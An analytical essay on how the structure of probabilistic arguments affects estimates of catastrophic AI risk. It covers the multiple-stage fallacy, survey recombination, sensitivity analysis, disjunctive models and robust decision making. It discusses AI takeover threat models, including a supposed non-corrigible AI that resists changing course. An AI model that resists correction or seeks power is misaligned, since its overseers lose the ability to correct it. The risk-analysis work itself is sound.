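Yudkowsky's first complaint was that people condition poorly. Even those who know to condition each stage on the earlier ones, he argued, change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one. His second was that people avoid extreme probabilities, especially if they have read a lot about overconfidence. The market odds implied something like 90% for one of Trump's two remaining stages and 80% for the other, and a forecaster without a market to cite might have been embarrassed to give such high figures. Anyone who keeps to middling probabilities can make any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. His third complaint was that people often leave out alternative routes, and so count a stage as necessary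 when the outcome could happen without it.

Jeff Kaufman, a blogger, estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that a person frozen after death would one day be revived. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained. He had left out alternative routes because he thought they added very little, and he gave physical revival, as opposed to scanning and simulating the brain, less than a 0.1% chance. He conceded part of the point about middling answers. His first version had so many catch-all categories that the chance of failure for "other" reasons came to 75%, which he later corrected.

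Kaufman also agreed that it is very hard to reason as though several surprising things had already happened. A comment under Yudkowsky's post gave an example from Kaufman's estimate. His figures implied only about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make most of the later failures less likely. Probably no one could adjust a long list of probabilities for every explanation of this kind.

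These are good reasons to distrust a product of many middling numbers, but they don't show that a direct guess would be better. Kaufman defended breaking estimates into stages because it makes people think through each step and counteracts the tendency to assume plans will go well. Businesses routinely estimate sales from the share of customers who get through each step towards a purchase, and he thought the results were much better than unaided guesses. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* describes breaking up questions as a major part of forecasting, which can keep biases in check when forecasters do it well. Carlsmith expects most people who reject his total would dispute particular credences, not just the decision to multiply them.

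The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake. Suppose someone lists ten independent routes to a catastrophe and gives each one 10%, because a lower number feels overconfident. The chance that at least one occurs is then 65%. If the right probability for each route were 2%, that chance would be 18%. Reluctance to give extreme probabilities lowers the total when every item on a list must happen, and raises it when any one of them is enough.

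Good Judgment explained the concern to its superforecasters and asked whether multiplying their credences gave a significantly different answer from the one they would have given to the whole question, and in which direction. Their direct estimate was higher than the product of their medians, as Yudkowsky would predict, although the use of medians may explain part of the gap. A survey by Alex Bates, described below, found a smaller gap in the same direction, with a direct estimate of 23.2% and a product of 18.7%. Both results are consistent with a downward bias from multiplication, but neither can show which figure was closer to the truth.

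### Recombining the answers of 42 people

Bates, who has a background in health economics and posts online as Froolow, wrote *'Dissolving' AI Risk* in 2022 for a contest run by the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency company FTX. The fund put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15% if someone builds AGI, and said that a figure as low as 3% would greatly change its plans. Bates argued that analysts had multiplied best guesses without accounting for uncertainty about them, and that accounting for it makes a risk below 3% more likely than not.

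Forty-two people answered the survey, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates recruited them from LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose readers tend to take AI risk seriously. The survey left out timelines, because the fund's question assumed that AGI exists, and it set no 2070 deadline. It added a question to distinguish AI that escapes control from AI that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe.

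| Premise in the survey | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Alignment difficulty | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| High-impact failures | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Disempowerment | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| Catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct estimate of the whole | 23.2% | 39.1% |

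The wording of Bates's question about high-impact failures may have raised the total. Bates asked only whether AGI would encounter inputs that gave it the power to cause a lot of damage, which is easier to satisfy than Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold. Most of the difference between the experts' product and everyone's comes from the disempowerment premise.

The averages in the table are geometric means of odds, converted back to probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The geometric mean for n forecasts is the nth root of the product of their odds. An answer of 100% has no finite odds, and a single answer of 0% would make the average 0%, so Bates changed these answers to 99% and 1%.

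Bates then built 5,000 synthetic forecasts. For each one, a computer randomly picked one respondent's answer to each of the six questions, drawing separately for each question, and multiplied the six answers. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. They argued that the average number of civilisations can be high even when there is a good chance that there are none, because a few possibilities with a great many civilisations can raise the average.

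Of the 5,000 synthetic forecasts, 33.2% put the risk below 1%, and about half put it below 3%. At the other end, 7.6% put it above 35%. The geometric mean of odds was 1.6%. (It is a coincidence that six toss-ups also multiply to 1.6%.)

Many of the results are low because one low answer makes the whole product low, and high answers can't make up for it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% wouldn't raise the product.

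Bates checked the simulation in several ways. Using only the experts' answers, or adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, reduced the share of forecasts below 3% from about half to between 35% and 40%. Merging steps to leave four premises made extremely low results rarer but hardly changed the geometric mean. When each of Carlsmith's credences varied by at most 1%, the simulation gave almost exactly his original estimate, as it should. The most damaging check came after publication, when Bates followed a reader's suggestion and removed the most extreme answers to each question. The geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%, so a handful of very low answers had produced much of the headline result.

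### Which average to bet on

Readers also objected to the geometric mean. The contest had asked for probabilities in the sense of fair betting odds, and when someone is unsure which of several probabilities is correct, the fair odds come from their arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean of the synthetic forecasts was 9.65%.

To see why, suppose a bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, and the probability of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 25%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. In 1,000 such bets, about 500 would have a 1% chance of winning and 500 a 49% chance, so a gambler could expect about 250 wins and a profit of $5,000. Someone who relied on the 9% figure would expect to lose about $11 per bet and would turn them all down.

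The simulation's results also conflict with a betting probability of 1.6%. If there were a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%, the betting probability would have to be at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, even if the risk were zero in every other case.

The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to pool different people's forecasts of the same event. It gives weight to the difference between 99% and 99.99%, which an arithmetic mean almost ignores, and there are theoretical and empirical arguments for using it by default. But pooling opinions is a different task from acting on one's own uncertainty. A person could pool the answers to each question with a geometric mean, decide how uncertain to be about each pooled figure, and still take an arithmetic mean over that uncertainty when choosing a bet.

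Part of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%, which Bates presented as the effect of taking uncertainty seriously, comes from changing the average. When the inputs vary independently, the arithmetic mean of their products equals the product of their arithmetic means, so it can be found without simulation. At a reader's request, Bates multiplied the arithmetic means of the survey answers and got 9.74%, which differs slightly from the simulated mean of 9.65% because some answers were missing. Averaging the answers to each question arithmetically instead of by odds therefore roughly halves the total, from 18.7% to 9.74%. The remaining fall, by a factor of six, comes from using the geometric mean to summarise the synthetic forecasts.

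Bates weakly preferred the geometric mean but replied that the choice was secondary, because no single average shows the spread. Bates gave the example of someone buying a house in an area where houses have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder tells the buyer that the chance is 50% for houses wired by a certain electrician and 1% for all the others. The buyer should replace the wiring if that electrician did it and do very little otherwise. Preparing for a 10% risk is wrong in both cases, so the most useful first step is to find out who did the wiring.

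This is a good argument for learning more before spending heavily, but it applies to AI only if the spread represents facts that someone could discover. Two people might both give a premise 50% for different reasons. One thinks the outcome depends on a future event as unpredictable as a coin toss. The other thinks the problem is either very easy or nearly impossible, and that research will soon show which. Their answers would look identical in the survey because it didn't let people describe their uncertainty. Some respondents complained that a single number couldn't express their view.

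The simulation therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Bates drew. About half of the random combinations of these 42 people's answers multiply to less than 3%. This doesn't show that humanity probably lives in a world where the risk is that low. Bates reports that nearly all the respondents thought the risk was above 1.6%.

The spread can't be used to judge a policy's value either, unless it separates what the policy can change from what it can't. Two survey respondents could both give a three-in-four chance that alignment is hopeless, but for different reasons. One might think the problem is insoluble in three out of four possible worlds, in which case alignment research would often be wasted. The other might think that careful developers could solve the problem but that careless ones will probably get the technology too, in which case a policy to keep it away from careless developers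 could do a great deal of good.

### Testing the independence assumption

Bates took each answer from a random respondent, which broke any connection between one person's answers to different questions. Suppose, as an extreme case, that Aida gives all six premises 10% and Bjorn gives them all 99%. Their own products are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer instead picks one of their two answers at random for each premise, the average product is only 2.6%.

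Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the inputs are correlated, and later tested the independence assumption by multiplying each respondent's own six answers. The arithmetic mean of those products was about 17.3%, compared with 9.65% for the synthetic forecasts, and the geometric mean of odds was 2.3%, compared with 1.6%. Mixing answers from different respondents had therefore lowered the arithmetic mean by almost half. Bates thought this error was tolerable when estimates differ by factors of ten or more. That may be fair for a rough description of opinion, but the error would matter to a funder whose decision depends on whether the risk is 10% or 17%.

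The credences of Carlsmith and his reviewers show a similar pattern. For example, across the ten complete sets of answers from the superforecasters, Carlsmith and his reviewers, excluding Thorstad's, the product of the answers in each set averages 10.6%. If the answer for each premise were instead drawn independently from the ten sets, the average product would fall to 6.4%.

Neither comparison establishes that the higher figure is right. Correlation between a person's answers may reflect a real common cause, such as how much power helps an AI system achieve its goals, in which case an analyst should keep the correlation. It may instead reflect general optimism or pessimism, and mixing the answers might remove some of that bias. Surveys of final numbers can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers would learn more by also asking respondents how their later answers would change if they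 learned that an earlier one was wrong.

### Which premise accounts for the spread

Bates also looked for the premise that best distinguishes a low-risk world from a high-risk one, by comparing the answers behind totals below 3% with those behind totals above 35%. Answers of 20% or less for alignment difficulty were common in the low group and almost absent from the high group. Disempowerment was the most informative of the premises in Carlsmith's argument, so Bates recommended more research into whether people could contain a misbehaving AI system.

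Variance-based sensitivity analysis is a more systematic way to ask the same question. Variance measures how widely the results of a model spread around their average. The first-order Sobol index of an input, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is the share of that variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the input's true value while the other inputs stayed uncertain. For a result Y and an input x,

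index = 1 − (average variance of Y once x is known ÷ variance of Y)

An index of zero means that learning the input alone wouldn't reduce the variance on average. The input may still matter in combination with others.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this to the question of whether AI systems that do AI research could set off progress that keeps accelerating without more computing hardware or more human researchers. In the model, this intelligence explosion happens only if the scores for two rates of improvement each exceed one. The first is the rate at which AI takes over research tasks, and the second is the rate at which it gets more research out of each unit of computing power.

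The model has six uncertain inputs, including growth in research staff and growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. Tadepalli drew values for all six independently, 200,000 times, from ranges based on published evidence. An explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen.

Efficiency progress had a Sobol index of 45%, growth in research staff had one of 11%, and none of the other four inputs exceeded 2%. Learning all five inputs other than efficiency progress would remove 24% of the variance. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs, since whether a given rate of efficiency progress is fast enough for an explosion depends on how quickly research staff are growing. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency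 progress, but occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli's model also shows a way to handle dependence. Its inputs are independent, but both scores depend partly on growth in research staff, so the scores tend to rise and fall together. The efficiency score exceeds one in 56% of draws, the task score in 85%, and both in 49%. If the scores were independent, both would exceed one in just under 48% of draws. The effect is small, but its cause is explicit in the model, so readers can examine it. A model of the six-step argument could likewise include an input such as the quality of government responses and make several premises depend on it.

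The indices are easy to calculate for the six-step argument if the credences vary independently. Let c be the standard deviation of a premise's credence (the square root of its variance) divided by its average. The index of premise i is then

c<sub>i</sub>² ÷ [(1 + c<sub>1</sub>²)(1 + c<sub>2</sub>²) … (1 + c<sub>6</sub>²) − 1]

For example, in the same ten sets of answers, disempowerment has an index of 27%, high-impact failures 18%, alignment difficulty 11%, timelines 9%, catastrophe 6% and incentives 3%. The remaining 26% comes from interactions. Settling both timelines and incentives would remove about 13% of the variance, about half as much as settling disempowerment alone.

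These shares are only as reliable as the answers behind them. The two very low answers that widened the range for disempowerment and high-impact failures also raise the indices of those premises. If all ten respondents had given the same wrong answer for a premise, its index would be zero, because the method measures only disagreement. Variance also gives most weight to the combinations with the highest totals, so the difference between a risk of 0.1% and one of 1% barely affects it.

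When the analysis is meant to inform a decision, it is often better to apply the index to a yes-or-no result, as Tadepalli did. A policymaker could ask which premise most affects whether the risk is high enough to justify a precaution. If any risk above 0.1% justified it, a premise that moves the total risk between 5% and 30% would account for much of the variance but would not affect the decision.

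## What happens when the structure of the argument changes

Carlsmith's six premises are only one way to divide up the question. Other analysts have used different steps or connected them differently, and similar probabilities for the individual steps can then give very different overall probabilities.

### Which outcome has more requirements

In Carlsmith's conjunctive argument, catastrophe requires many conditions to hold. Nate Soares thinks that survival does instead, which makes catastrophe disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures is enough to cause it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he sketched an argument in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem of alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take alignment seriously and work on it competently. Someone trying not to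 sound overconfident might give these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares chose these numbers to show that moderate answers can imply a high risk, not as his own estimates.

Carlsmith's appendix includes a version of the argument about things going well. In that version, humanity is safe if any one of the dangerous conditions fails, so the structure is the same and a 5% chance of catastrophe becomes a 95% chance of avoiding it. Soares instead wanted people to compare a list of requirements for catastrophe with a list of requirements for survival.

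An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are three safeguards against catastrophe, each with a 50% chance of working. Researchers might solve alignment, developers might hold back unsafe systems, and governments might contain any system that escapes.

| Safeguards that must work for humanity to survive | Chance of catastrophe if they work independently | Chance of catastrophe if they all work or all fail together |
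|---|---|---|
| Any one | 12.5% | 50% |
| Any two | 50% | 50% |
| All three | 87.5% | 50% |

Suppose two people agree that each of three independent safeguards has a 50% chance of working. The first thinks one working safeguard is enough to prevent catastrophe, so they would put the risk at 12.5%. The second thinks all three must work, so they would put it at 87.5%. With six safeguards, the figures would be 1.6% and 98.4%.

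Facts about the world can favour one structure over the other. A single safeguard might be enough if governments could shut down a system that researchers had failed to align, or if early failures were small enough for people to recover and correct their mistakes. More things must go right for people to survive if many developers can build dangerous systems and a single uncontrolled system can do permanent damage. For example, if each of 20 developers independently had a 5% chance of releasing such a system, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

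Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without everything on Soares's list. For instance, researchers might solve an easy version of the problem in less than 20 years. The 22.5% figure is based on the assumption that humanity has no chance if any of the three conditions fails. If it had a 40% chance in those cases, its overall chance of survival would be 53.5%.

He also argued that some claims are conjunctive however people phrase them, such as a prediction that lightning will strike someone while a shark is eating them, shortly after they win the lottery. An analyst should therefore look for the separate things an outcome really requires, and make any shared cause a separate premise. Carlsmith doubted that scenarios outside his premises made up as much as half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If he was right, including them would less than double his original estimate of 5.1%.

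Soares also tried the six-premise version, and his credences multiplied to 69%, versus 77% for his three premises. He had expected the longer version to give a lower number, but the difference is small compared with his disagreement with Carlsmith. Someone with a firm view of the overall conclusion can adjust their credences in either list of premises to match it.

### What the survival argument takes for granted

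Soares later expanded his argument in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), where he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He listed more than a dozen things that need to go right. Some concern the world situation, such as whether a leading organisation has enough time to make its system safe. Others concern technical research or the inner workings of the organisation building the system, including whether it can tell a real solution from a fake one.

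He didn't multiply probabilities for these items. He accepted that they are correlated, and that a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination. His pessimism rests largely on a common cause, what he sees as humanity's incompetence, and he cited the American government's response to COVID-19 as evidence. He wrote that adding more problems to the list can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about competence. This puts him close to the last column of the table, where the number of safeguards makes no difference. Evidence about how well institutions handle AI should therefore change his estimate more than any argument about how long the list is.

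One reader objected that the list omits a crucial assumption, that an early misaligned system would defeat humanity. Carlsmith's argument states a similar claim in its disempowerment premise, to which he gave 40%. Leaving a claim out of a list of requirements can have the same effect as giving it a probability of 100%.

### Avoiding catastrophe by a date and reaching lasting safety

Eli Lifland also thought that Carlsmith's structure would lead people to give estimates that are too low. The six premises are about whether a catastrophe happens by 2070. Lifland wanted people to also ask whether humanity reaches a state in which such a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He compared this to a strategy board game, where good players aim for positions from which they can expect to win.

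Two imaginary worlds both reach 2070 without a catastrophe. In one, people have found a reliable way to keep advanced AI under control. In the other, they have been lucky, and a 1% risk remains every year. Carlsmith's conclusion is false in both worlds, but the second has only about a 37% chance of avoiding a catastrophe over the following century.

Lifland worried that a question about avoiding catastrophe makes people picture a particular AI system and ask whether it could take over. But lasting safety would require stopping every developer from deploying a system capable of taking over. Some premises might therefore warrant very high probabilities, which people are reluctant to give.

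Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other subjects, including misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to it. Lifland accepted that some of these were outside the report's scope, but still thought it important to work out which states would be stable. The distinction also affects policy, because a ten-year delay could reduce the risk before 2070 without improving long-term safety, unless people used the time to solve the problem or to build institutions that could control it.

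### A race between catastrophe and alignment

In Carlsmith's model the steps have an order but no dates, apart from the 2070 deadline. Bates, whose first simulation recombined survey answers, built a second model in 2023 to find out what happens when the timing is uncertain. It treats the future as a race between three outcomes:

- an AI system that people don't control causes a catastrophe, through the same steps as in Carlsmith's argument;
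- researchers solve alignment so completely that this risk falls to zero;
- something else ruins humanity's prospects first, such as a pandemic, a permanent totalitarian government or the deliberate use of AI to cause a catastrophe.

Bates kept the probabilities of the steps fixed at their survey averages and drew the time between steps at random from the survey answers. He assumed that AI would be invented before 2070. He then ran thousands of simulations and counted how often each outcome came first. The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 6.7%, compared with 9.8% in a model without timing.

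The fall comes partly from using a spread of dates instead of typical ones. The median respondent expected catastrophe between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates asked, and a solution to alignment in 2060. If both happened at their median dates, the solution would always come a few years too late. But about a fifth of the responses put the solution before catastrophe, and it also came first in some of the simulations.

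As a simpler illustration of the effect, suppose catastrophe would come in 2055 on average and alignment in 2060, and that the two dates are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of ten years. Alignment would then come first about 36% of the time, which would reduce a 9.8% risk to about 6.3%.

Part of the reduction doesn't make humanity safer, because in some of the simulated races another disaster happened first and AI could no longer cause the catastrophe. Bates acknowledged that much of the probability had moved to outcomes such as nuclear war and totalitarian rule. A government that wants to protect people from all disasters shouldn't count that part of the reduction as a benefit.

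The race model may also count the chance of solving alignment twice. Survey respondents may have given lower probabilities to high-impact failures or disempowerment because they expected researchers to solve alignment in time. If so, the model lowers its risk estimate a second time for the same reason. A better survey would ask how likely each step is if nobody has solved alignment by then and, separately, when a solution might come.

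The race matters less if AI arrives soon. In Bates's model, moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had more time to find a solution. Each year of delay added about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good future with AI, though Bates had little confidence in that figure. The figure also depends on time being the main constraint, but money or expertise might matter more. Since AI has advanced faster than many forecasters expected, the 6.7% result now deserves less weight than it did in 2023.

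Bates also tried a version in which a reliable test for misalignment could prevent disaster before anyone had a complete solution, and the estimated risk fell substantially further. The race model can help answer questions about delay that a model without dates can't, but it also adds assumptions about how alignment research works that Carlsmith can leave open. Bates doesn't claim that it is better than Carlsmith's model for every purpose.

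### A model with adjustable assumptions

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a map of the main hypotheses about catastrophic AI risk and how they affect one another. The project aimed to map the disagreements about this risk before quantifying them. It extended an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, using published research and discussions with experts, and began turning the map into software that could accept probability estimates.

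Martin, Chrisman and Englander later built an interactive model for the project around Carlsmith's six premises. Users can enter their own credences or select those of Carlsmith and his reviewers. The reviewers' median total is 9.15%. These choices change only the numbers, not the structure of the argument.

Another setting replaces each credence with a range of values, much as Bates's first simulation did. As the ranges widen, the median result for Carlsmith's answers falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes. Martin, Chrisman and Englander point out that the median would rise instead in a model where survival requires many conditions to hold.

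Suppose each of the three safeguards is equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of working, independently of the others. If any one is enough, the mean risk is still 12.5%, but the median falls to 8%. If all three are necessary, the mean is still 87.5%, but the median rises to 92%. Greater doubt about the inputs is therefore not by itself a reason to think the world is safer or more dangerous.

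The setting closest to a structural switch lets users combine the six-step result with an outside view, an estimate based on broadly similar cases. For example, users can consider how often past predictions of extinction or technological transformation were right, or the argument that a more intelligent species tends to displace a less intelligent one. These comparisons can move the estimate in opposite directions.

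The effect of this setting depends on the outside estimate and its weight. Suppose the software takes a weighted average. If the six-step result of 5.1% counts three times as much as an outside estimate of 1%, the combined estimate is 4.1%. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would give 3.1%. With an outside estimate of 20%, the combined estimate would be 8.8% under the three-to-one weighting and 12.6% under equal weights.

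None of these settings adds a new route to catastrophe or makes survival depend on several conditions. Martin, Chrisman and Englander discuss both a survival-based model and a shorter chain as possible additions. Workshop participants also found problems in Carlsmith's steps that moving the sliders can't fix. Even if alignment is difficult, some careful developers might build safe systems, which could help defend against the unsafe ones. Anyone estimating the probability of high-impact failures has to consider worlds with and without such defenders. Participants also thought that a trillion dollars of damage was an awkward intermediate step in a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure.

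Models of this kind can still help people agree on what to do. Martin, Chrisman and Englander describe a decades-long dispute among environmental groups, oil companies, fishing interests and government agencies over how to decommission oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. After a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions, aims and options, 20 of the 22 organisations supported the same plan.

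Comparing structures may also become easier. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) used language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each claim depends on others. The system converted Carlsmith's argument in minutes, a job that had taken people weeks. The conversion is imperfect, so someone still has to check that the diagram matches the argument.

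### Adding a second route

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) allows for two routes to extinction or permanent disempowerment. Both begin with transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. In the formula below, p<sub>1</sub> is the probability that this AI arrives within a chosen period, and p<sub>2</sub> is the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions. Given a takeover, p<sub>3</sub> is the probability that its goals are misaligned from the start. If its goals are good at first, p<sub>4</sub> is the probability that it isn't corrigible, meaning it won't correct them when circumstances change or new information shows they were flawed.

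risk = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>p<sub>3</sub> + p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>3</sub>)p<sub>4</sub>

The first term covers systems that are misaligned from the start. The second covers systems that begin with good goals but later cause disaster because they can't be corrected. Growiec and Prettner give the example of an AI system that causes severe climate change through rapid economic growth and resists changing course.

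A second route makes the total risk less sensitive to initial misalignment. If all four probabilities are 50%, the risk is 18.8%. Halving p<sub>3</sub> lowers it only to 15.6%, because some of the systems that now start out aligned still fail later. In a single chain of p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and p<sub>3</sub>, the same change would halve the risk. Halving p<sub>1</sub> or p<sub>2</sub> still halves the total risk, because both routes depend on them.

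The table uses four sets of values that Growiec and Prettner chose to illustrate different outlooks. The last three columns are further calculations from the formula.

| p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, p<sub>3</sub>, p<sub>4</sub> | Total risk | Risk from initial misalignment alone | Total if initial misalignment never happens | Total if takeover is half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
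| 100%, 30%, 30%, 50% | 19.5% | 9.0% | 15.0% | 9.8% |
| 100%, 80%, 10%, 10% | 15.2% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 90%, 95%, 90%, 90% | 84.6% | 77.0% | 77.0% | 42.3% |

In the second row, initial misalignment accounts for 9 percentage points of the risk, but preventing it lowers the total by only 4.5 points. The first two rows have nearly the same total risk, so a policymaker who saw only the totals would miss that preventing initial misalignment removes a third of the risk in one case and less than a quarter in the other.

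The formula also leaves out some routes to catastrophe, because it assumes that AI poses no existential risk without a takeover. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the total risk.

### Routes without a sudden disaster

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a route to catastrophe that involves no sudden disaster. People and institutions might hand over more and more decisions to AI because it does the work well. Each handover could be reasonable, but people might eventually lose the knowledge and institutions they would need to take control back. Humanity could then be permanently disempowered while remaining healthy and prosperous. Carlsmith's argument doesn't cover this route if the AI systems never seek power in unintended ways.

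They divide the total into two parts:

total risk = P(acute catastrophe) × P(permanent loss given that catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without an acute catastrophe)

Permanent loss here means extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, or permanent disempowerment. An analyst can leave out gradual disempowerment only by assuming that its probability is zero. Suppose an acute catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 20% chance of leading to permanent loss, while gradual disempowerment adds 3 percentage points to the risk. The total chance of permanent loss is then 5%. Better disaster recovery that halves the chance of permanent loss after a catastrophe would reduce the total to 4%. If the analyst left out gradual disempowerment, the same policy would appear to halve the risk.

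Sienicki and Sienicki also reject a universal formula that multiplies factors such as an AI system's capability, autonomy and access to the outside world. Such a formula would assign zero risk to a system with no autonomy, even though it could still help someone carry out an attack. They propose separate models for misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competitive pressure. They don't estimate the probability of catastrophe from each of these problems, and the probabilities can't simply be added because one problem can worsen another.

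Adding routes to catastrophe can change whether a policy looks helpful. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a tension between controlling AI and distributing it widely. Restricting access to powerful models may reduce some dangers but make it easier for a few people to concentrate power. In an invented example, uncontrolled AI carries a 6% risk and concentrated power a separate 3% risk. A restriction that halves the first risk and doubles the second leaves the sum at 9%. A model that included only uncontrolled AI would show the restriction halving the risk.

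### Whether structure or numbers matter more

Among the published estimates, differences in numbers explain more of the disagreement than differences in structure. Garfinkel and Kokotajlo used the same six premises, but the products of their credences differ by a factor of about a hundred. Among the changes in structure, Bates's race model reduced the risk by about a third, and Soares's totals for the short and long arguments differed by about a tenth. The second route in Growiec and Prettner's formula adds between 10% and slightly over 100% of the original amount in the four cases above.

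This comparison is limited because analysts have tried far fewer structures than sets of numbers. In the three-safeguard example, changing the structure can multiply the risk by seven while the inputs stay at 50%. Structure therefore matters most for people who have no firm view of the total risk and calculate it from moderate estimates. It can also matter a great deal for choosing a policy, even when two models give similar totals.

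Martin, Chrisman and Englander propose treating models as competing experts and giving each a weight. This is defensible if the models are genuine alternatives and estimate the probability of the same event. A weighted arithmetic mean then gives the fair betting odds, for the same reason as with uncertain credences. But the models often concern different events. Carlsmith's original estimate has a 2070 deadline, Soares's estimate of more than 90% covers our lifetimes, and Bates's result assumes that AI is invented. Some models also cover different dangers and leave others out. Averaging these would understate the risk, so an analyst should instead combine the routes to catastrophe and allow for overlap.

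Even a valid average of the risk across structures can conceal how much a policy's effect depends on the structure. Suppose each of the three safeguards has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others. The risk is 51.2% if any one is enough and 99.2% if all three are necessary, so someone who considers the two structures equally likely would put it at 75.2%. Making one safeguard completely reliable would eliminate the risk under the first structure but reduce it by only 3.2 percentage points under the second. Calculating a policy's effect under each structure before averaging is therefore more useful. A policymaker can then average the effects if the weights are defensible, or otherwise look for a policy that does reasonably well under both structures.

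## How water and climate planners stress test plans

Water and climate planners have spent decades looking for policies that do reasonably well under assumptions nobody can settle. Many of them use Robust Decision Making (RDM), which grew out of an argument at RAND in the 1980s about computer simulations of war. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982, Britain sent a fleet, and everyone knew which forces would meet. RAND's sceptics challenged the colleagues who favoured combat models to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying they used their models for insight, not prediction. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

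In RDM, analysts use such models to search for the conditions in which a proposed plan fails. People who disagree about the future can do this together because they don't first have to agree on how likely each future is.

### Testing a water plan in southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which served about 800,000 people in southern California, drew up a long-term water plan in 2005. It intended to use 75% more groundwater and more than six times as much recycled wastewater by 2025. The agency was confident the plan would work in the climate of recent decades but hadn't considered climate change. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how researchers tested the plan with RDM.

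In an RDM study, the people with a stake in the decision first decide what they want to achieve and which options to consider, and list what they don't know. They and the analysts then divide the problem into four parts.

| Part of the problem | What it contains | Inland Empire's version |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainties | Things the planners don't know or can't control | Climate, water demand, imports, how much rain reaches the groundwater, delays to projects, future costs |
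| Policies | Actions the planners could take | The 2005 plan, with or without extra recycling, stormwater capture, water efficiency and groundwater storage |
| Relationships | A model that links actions and conditions to results | A simulation of water flowing into, through and out of the region |
| Measures | What counts as success or failure | The total cost of supplying water and covering shortages until 2040 |

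Keeping the parts separate makes it easier to see what a disagreement is about. Someone who thinks the agency should tolerate higher costs can change the definition of failure and reuse the same simulations, but someone who thinks the model exaggerates how fast groundwater refills has to change the relationships in the model and rerun the simulations.

Planners next test the plan against many possible futures. Climate researchers combined 21 climate models, which projected that winter rain and snow in the region could rise by about 10% or fall by up to 20%. The researchers used these models to produce hundreds of possible weather sequences, and the RAND team combined the sequences with different assumptions about the other uncertainties. The plan did well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter, so the team focused on 200 futures with less rain and snow.

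The team counted the plan as failing if its total cost exceeded $3.75 billion, about 20% more than the agency would pay if all its planning assumptions were correct. In one failing future, supplying water cost $3.4 billion and covering shortages cost another $1.9 billion. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures. That share can't be read as a 60% probability of failure, because the team had left out the wetter futures and had no reason to consider the remaining ones equally likely.

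The analysts then looked for what the failures had in common. High costs were likely only when three things happened together: rain and snow declined sharply, climate change greatly reduced water imports, and less rain soaked into the groundwater basin. This result was more useful than the number of failures because it showed the agency which conditions to watch for.

After finding where a plan fails, planners revise it and test it again. The RAND team tried eight revisions. Four added projects immediately and changed nothing later. The other four also monitored the gap between available supply and demand, and added water efficiency and stormwater capture if the gap's five-year average fell below a set level. Adding this monitoring rule to the original plan reduced the failures from nearly 120 to 30. Making every improvement at the start eliminated almost all the failures.

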